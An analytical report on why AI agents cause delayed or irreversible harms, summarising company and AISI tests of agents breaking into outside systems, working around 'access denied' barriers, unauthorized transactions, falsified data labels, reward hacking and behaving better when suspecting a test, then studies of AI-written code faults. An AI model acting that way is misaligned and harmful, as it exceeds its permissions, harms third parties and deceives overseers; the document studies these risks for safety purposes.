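Anthropic's models improved steeply on tests, and serious incidents followed. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. It also reports that the model is Anthropic's best aligned and the one that poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true if people trust a better agent with more consequential work.

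Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting it work as an agent more widely inside the company. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviors emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, and long runs on networked systems were hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic calls the final version greatly improved.

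The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that protect Anthropic's general-release models against hacking were off, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the result suggests that a low score on one test of destructive actions may not predict behavior on a very different task.

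In monitored use of the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. All of these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. A completion is usually one response by the model, and a long job can contain hundreds. If a job takes 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one during the job is about 2%. The rate per job can therefore rise as jobs get longer, even if the rate per completion stays the same.

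### What the companies changed

OpenAI's own descriptions of its training attribute little to the length of episodes:

| Model | Change in behavior | What OpenAI reports about its training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Overwrote fewer user edits | Simulated a user and rewarded the agent for keeping that user's edits |
| GPT-5.5 | Undid its own changes much better | Practiced this after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work |
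| GPT-5.6 Sol | Overwrote slightly more, more level-3 actions | Aimed for more autonomy without extra cautious prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fewer level-3 actions | Changed the training data and grading, taught principles through varied examples, penalized cheating and unauthorized actions |

Only the entry for GPT-5.5 mentions long rollouts, and OpenAI combined them with a targeted reward. After a long rollout, the agent's changes are mixed up with the user's, which gives the agent a chance to learn to tell them apart, but it still needs a reward for doing so. To separate the effect of rollout length from that of the reward, OpenAI would have to train one model on long rollouts without the reward and another on short rollouts with it, and it reports neither.

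Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.5, yet it took serious unwanted actions more often. This is some evidence against the view that longer training episodes are enough to make agents more careful. OpenAI doesn't publish the length of its training episodes, so Sol's could have been shorter than GPT-5.5's. If they were longer, the extra length didn't prevent the increase in unwanted actions, and it may have encouraged the persistence that OpenAI blames for them.

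Written instructions also have a large effect. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, where every task had a safe solution. It then repeated the tests with a policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask for approval:

| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
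| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The policy removed more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes without changing the model. Users get the policy by default, so they would notice a drop from 8.0% to 3.0%, rather than the drop from 18.8% to 3.4% seen without the policy.

Some of Astra's carefulness carries over to situations it didn't train on. After OpenAI finished training Astra, it built a test in which the agent runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. That is more encouraging than the result for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose training with a simulated user didn't help when it had to undo its own changes.

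Live monitoring can't explain this gain, because OpenAI switched it off along with its other safeguards for the test. OpenAI also monitors its training runs, which may have helped indirectly by letting it correct rewards that encourage bad behavior.

After several security incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior, and it is expanding its alignment training. It says reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. So more training can make agents less careful if some of the new environments reward recklessness.

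### Behaving well because it might be a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work. In the deployment simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%.

Suspicion that the model writes down probably doesn't fully explain the drop in serious flags. If Astra had behaved perfectly in the 9.6% of tasks where it voiced suspicion and exactly like Sol in the rest, it would have received about 66 serious flags, not 34, assuming such flags were spread evenly across tasks. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. Neither comparison rules out suspicion that the model never writes down.

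Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to detect when it suspects a test but doesn't say so. In Anthropic's automated behavioral audits, these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

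It can make behavior worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. An agent that treats its surroundings as a toy may take less care, and it will sometimes be wrong about them. (Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.)

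Astra's results differed on two similar hacking tests, which shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. OpenAI built one test after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. The test gave agents extremely difficult hacking problems and included an easier target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest setting, and Astra never did. AISI then simulated a difficult hacking task in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use.

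Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. It may have attacked only because it recognized the simulation, in which case the 60 attacks overstate the danger. AISI is still investigating this, and notes that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

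### Foreseeing harm and caring about it

More capable agents could plausibly be more careful even without special training, because many accidents happen when the agent doesn't realize what a command will do. The home-directory deletions happened this way, and an agent that understood the command better would not have run it. The same argument applies to delayed costs. An agent that can work out which customers will miss an invoice next month doesn't need to have seen an invoice run in training.

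The reply is that foresight helps only if the agent gives the harm some weight. Suppose the billing agent can save effort worth 0.02 points by skipping a backup, and that losing the data would cost the company the equivalent of 1 point:

- A weak agent thinks the chance of loss is 1%. It expects a cost of 0.01, so it skips the backup.
- A better agent correctly puts the chance at 10%. It expects a cost of 0.10, so it makes the backup.
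- An equally good forecaster that counts the company's losses at a tenth of their value is back to 0.01, so it skips the backup too.

Foresight can make things worse if the agent is mainly trying to get a high score, because the agent can also predict which harms the grader will detect.

The three versions of GPT-5.6 allow a rough check of whether more capable models are more careful, since they belong to the same generation. On the destructive-actions test, the larger models did better, with Luna, the smallest, scoring 0.73, Terra 0.81 and Sol 0.83. But in the simulated workplaces without the approval policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of cases, compared with 33.5% for Luna and 24.6% for Terra. Avoiding an overwrite takes skill at tracking edits, while avoiding unauthorized spending depends more on whether the agent thinks it needs permission.

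AISI's simulation suggests that Astra often recognized the limits of its task and went past them anyway. In a group of attempts likely to produce such behavior, it considered what the task allowed every time. It often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had recognized them as automated. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the attacks fell from 60 in 499 attempts to 2 in 500. Astra evidently gave a clear rule much more weight than one it had to infer.

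A result from Apollo Research supports the optimists. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would later cause harm, and Astra never falsified labels. At the earlier rate, it would have done so in about 34 runs. In this task, knowing about the later harm seems to have been enough to stop Astra from falsifying labels.

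But Apollo's prompt warned the model about the harm, so the model didn't have to foresee it, and such an explicit warning may also look like part of a test. Suspicion of being tested appeared in 41.1% of Apollo's samples from Astra at its second-highest setting and in 50.6% at its highest. Apollo regards the low rates of misbehavior as weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere. In the billing job, nobody would warn the agent about renewal dates. It would have to foresee the missing invoices on its own, and then spend time preventing a loss that no grader would see.

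## Do the harms of more capable agents take longer to appear?

Nobody has measured whether harm from more capable agents takes longer to appear. The closest evidence comes from software, because a project's version history often shows when a developer introduced a fault and when somebody fixed it. These histories cover decades of human-written code but about two years at most of code from AI agents, and many faults stay hidden for longer than that.

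### How long faults stay hidden

In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) analyzed 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Kernel developers often label a fix with the earlier change that caused the bug, so Qu could calculate how long each bug lasted. The average was 2.1 years, and the longest was 20.7 years. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years and reports that developers found 86.5% of the bugs within five years.

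The coverage model used earlier assumed exponential delays, so an average delay of 2.1 years would imply a median of about 1.5. In practice, developers find many bugs sooner than the model predicts, while a minority stay hidden for much longer. Subtle bugs are more likely to be in that minority. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) notes that race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, last more than twice as long as other kinds of bugs.

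Estimates of the delay for security flaws range from about one year to four. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), a study of automated bug-finding, cites an earlier median of 438 days for security bugs in open-source projects. GitHub, a code-hosting site, estimated in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, but it says its method probably overstates the delay. Once somebody discloses the flaw, a fix takes about 4.4 weeks, so nearly all the delay comes before anyone notices it.

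Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues (2023) found in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* that half of the vulnerabilities they studied stayed unfixed for more than a year. On average, at least four changes contributed to each one. Even a developer who waited years for such a flaw to surface would have to divide the blame among several edits.

### Following AI-written code

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed AI-written and human-written code in 182 active open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For every added line, they recorded whether a later change altered or removed it, and whether that change was a bug fix. They identified agents' work by the signatures agents leave on their changes, so some of the code counted as human probably had AI help.

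AI-written lines changed about as often as human-written ones. The estimated rate was 11% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 45% higher. But bug fixes changed more of the AI-written lines, 4.0% within 180 days compared with 2.7% of human-written lines. After adjusting for the project and the type of file, Xia and Miller estimate that the rate of corrections was 49% higher for AI-written code, with an interval from 5% to 112%.

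Fixes to both kinds of code were most frequent in the first few weeks. The gap between the two curves opened early, and they then ran roughly parallel. Among faults that surfaced within the year, those in AI-written code did not take noticeably longer to appear.

Results like these depend heavily on method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that code from Devin, an autonomous agent, needed changing sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the agent and human labels. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more comparisons than chance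 would produce. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, whether AI-written code needed more corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change.

Most of the other studies that Rahman and colleagues list followed code for three weeks, 30 days or 90 days. Even Xia and Miller's 13 months is shorter than the 438-day median for security bugs.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers before and after about 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 projects. They found 484,366 new issues, 89.3% of which were poor style or structure rather than errors or security risks. They then looked for these issues in the latest version of each project:

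| Time since the agent introduced the issue | Share still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The flat pattern suggests that developers remove most issues fairly soon and rarely return to the rest. If they removed issues at a steady pace, the oldest group would have the fewest left. This reading is tentative, because the groups come from different periods and the tracking was wrong in about 15% of a hand-checked sample. Individual cases vary widely. Developers fixed one careless error handler within hours but took 42 days to fix an undefined variable that would make the program fail. A web request with no time limit, which an agent added in December 2024, was still there when the study ended.

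A grader with the same checkers could have penalized all these issues within minutes. They remained because nobody ran the checks or acted on the results, so longer training episodes would make no difference.

Other costs build up across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that these increases slowed later work on the projects. Someone who looked only at the first month would have seen little of this cost.

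### Making agents build on earlier work

Some faults stay hidden until somebody changes the code around them. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with pairs of tasks. They removed working functions from a project, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed all the tests of the original behavior. An agent then did a second task, such as fixing a bug, once on the rewritten code and once on the human original.

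Agents usually solved fewer of the second tasks when they built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7, but agents did at least as well on agent code in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to predict which tasks would go wrong, while small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. Both versions of the code would have earned full marks in an episode with only the first task.

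Several benchmarks extend this idea to longer histories. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, give agents an old version of a project and the tests from a later version, on average 233 days and 71 changes ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. (The benchmark began with 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226.) The score gives more weight to later rounds:

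Score = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γ^*n* × *a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γ^*n*)

Here γ is at least 1, and *a* measures progress after each round, from −1 (every test that passed at the start now fails) to 1 (all the target tests pass). With γ at 2, an agent whose progress goes from 0.6 down to 0.2 scores 0.33, while one that goes from 0.2 up to 0.6 scores 0.47. A plain average would give both 0.4. A shortcut that makes later work harder therefore lowers the score.

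In more than three-quarters of their tasks, most of the 20 models broke something that had worked. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones.

*SWE-EVO* (2025) asks an agent to make all the changes between two releases of a program. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 21% of these tasks, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of separate bug fixes. Each task starts from the human developers' code, so an agent can break existing features but never has to build on its own mistakes from earlier tasks.

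In *SWE-Chain* (2026), by contrast, the agent's version of one release is the starting point for the next. Across 155 upgrades in 12 chains, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behavior and GPT-5.5 passed 57.5%, while nine set-ups averaged 44.8%. How much the agents broke depended strongly on the instructions. On one chain, when Opus 4.7 received only a description of the problems to solve, it broke about twelve old tests for every new one it passed. When the instructions also described the expected behavior and constraints, it broke about one old test for every seven new ones it passed.

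*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 development goals in seven projects, either giving them correct code at the start of each goal or having them build continuously on their own earlier work. Scores fell from above 80% on the separate goals to at most 38% on the continuous sequence. No model fully achieved more than 13.4% of the goals. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate, but they introduced faults faster than they repaired them. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on the separate goals and 21.1% on the continuous sequence.

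All these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the best current ones would probably do better. The benchmarks also show that how long some faults take to appear depends on when the code is next changed. One chain in SWE-Chain covers eight months of releases of a data-analysis library, and Opus 4.7 spent about three and a half hours on an average chain. A training episode of that length could expose faults that a real team would not have encountered for months.

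### Why delays may grow

Companies will probably assign more capable agents to systems that last longer and serve more people. A fault in a script that somebody uses once has little time to surface, whereas a fault in a new billing system might surface years later, since the system might run for ten years. This effect is conjectural for agents, but Qu's figures for human code show that delays vary with the kind of system. Bugs in drivers for CAN bus, a network common in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, twice the average for the whole kernel. But more users can also shorten the delay, because more people can notice a fault.

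Training also tends to remove the mistakes that cause harm quickly first, because those are the ones it can penalize. Suppose an agent causes 100 harms a year, of which 90 appear within an hour and 10 take a year to appear. The average delay is a little over five weeks. If training removes nine-tenths of the quick harms and none of the slow ones, 19 remain. The average delay rises to more than six months, even though the agent now does far less harm.

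Nobody has measured this shift in agents, so it is also conjecture. One result from SWE-CI fits it. Code from 15 of the 20 models beat human code on surface style, which is easy to check, but code from all 20 did worse on a deeper measure of maintainability. However, Xia and Miller found that the extra corrections to AI-written code began almost at once, which is evidence against the shift.

Many copies of an agent can also cause harm together that no single copy would cause. Suppose copies of an agent write billing programs for many companies, and each program sends the tax-rate supplier 2,000 requests an hour. If the supplier can handle 100,000, the fifty-first program overloads it. No training score would reflect this, because each attempt runs alone. The overload would happen only once enough companies used the agent, perhaps months after training.

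This is also conjecture, although Xia and Miller measured a milder kind of accumulation within single projects. When the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a change in the next month was a correction were about 8% higher. This association may have other causes.

### Why delays may shrink

Better testing and AI review could find flaws sooner. FAUN.dev reports that developers found 69% of the kernel bugs from 2022 within a year, and that discovery has sped up over time. The 69% is probably too high, because the data leave out bugs that nobody has found yet. Qu also built VulnBERT, a model that looks for bugs in a change when a developer submits it. It caught 92.2% of past changes that had introduced bugs, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. If it did as well on new code, most such bugs would have a harm horizon of minutes. But the test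 used only bugs that people had eventually found, so it doesn't measure how well the model detects the kinds that people still miss.

Better detection can also make delays look longer for a while. A reviewer that uncovers a twenty-year-old bug raises the average age of the bugs on record, even if it catches new ones the day they are introduced.

Capable agents might also monitor and repair their own work. Xia and Miller found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues counted all modifications and found that humans made most of them by every measure they used. Agents therefore do some of the repairs, but neither study shows that they find faults sooner than people would. Agents fell behind in SWE-Milestone. The steady improvement on SWE-CI makes it more plausible that future agents will keep up, but this is still a conjecture.

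Simulation can make delayed harms appear sooner, as the benchmarks of evolving code show for faults that later changes expose. This is still conjecture for harms that depend on customers, attackers or competitors, because someone first has to model their behavior well enough.

### What catching up would take

Because coverage depends on the observed period relative to the typical delay, training catches up only if that period grows faster than the delay. If the period doubles every *a* months and the delay every *b* months, the number of months until the two are equal is:

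log₂(delay today / period today) / (1/*a* − 1/*b*)

Four hours is a reasonable figure for a long episode today, and the 438-day median for security bugs is about 2,600 times as long. That is a little over 11 doublings. The rates for the observed period below come from the earlier estimates for task horizons and clock time, and the rates for the delay are invented:

| Observed period doubles every | Delay stays the same | Delay doubles every 2 years | Delay doubles every 7.2 months |
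|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.4 years | 4.0 years | 6.8 years |
| 7.2 months | 6.8 years | 9.7 years | Never |

Even in the best case, a developer who relied on real time would then wait 438 days for each score. A simulated calendar or a good reviewer can provide one much sooner.

The best approach for the billing service therefore differs from one harm to the next:

| Harm | Delay compared with a four-hour episode | Most practical way to include it |
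|---|---|---|
| Broken tests | Much shorter | Run the tests, as graders already do |
| Colleague's lost work | About as long | Simulate a colleague and check the files |
| Unbilled customers | About 170 times as long | Simulate a month that ends with an invoice run |
| Security flaw | About 2,600 times as long, at the median | Have a reviewer look for it |
| Supplier's overloaded server | About as long | Add a stand-in that slows down under load |

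Real episodes might one day last long enough for the invoice run, but probably not for most security flaws.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Reinforcement learning teaches an agent to avoid a harm by letting it happen, lowering the score and trying again, usually many times. Suppose the billing agent deletes the only copy of the customers' payment records, or its security flaw lets an attacker publish them. Lowering the agent's score won't restore the records or make them private again.

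To learn from real permanent losses, the developer would need to cause several. If one job in 10,000 ends in such a loss, the developer would need to run 10,000 real jobs, on average, to get each example. Longer episodes don't help, because the loss is just as permanent whether the agent is scored after an hour or a year, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to update the agent.

An agent can therefore practice avoiding such harms only in simulation, such as a system with invented customers or a model's forecast of what an action would cause. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also discusses training on logs of past activity, which avoids the danger of experimenting in the real world. These logs can contain real disasters for the agent to learn from. But Qi and colleagues warn that an agent trained this way may behave unpredictably when conditions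 differ even slightly from those in the logs.

Logs don't contain catastrophes that have never happened. To train an agent to avoid one, someone has to imagine it and build it into a simulation, and the agent then has to be as careful with real payment records as it was with the invented ones.
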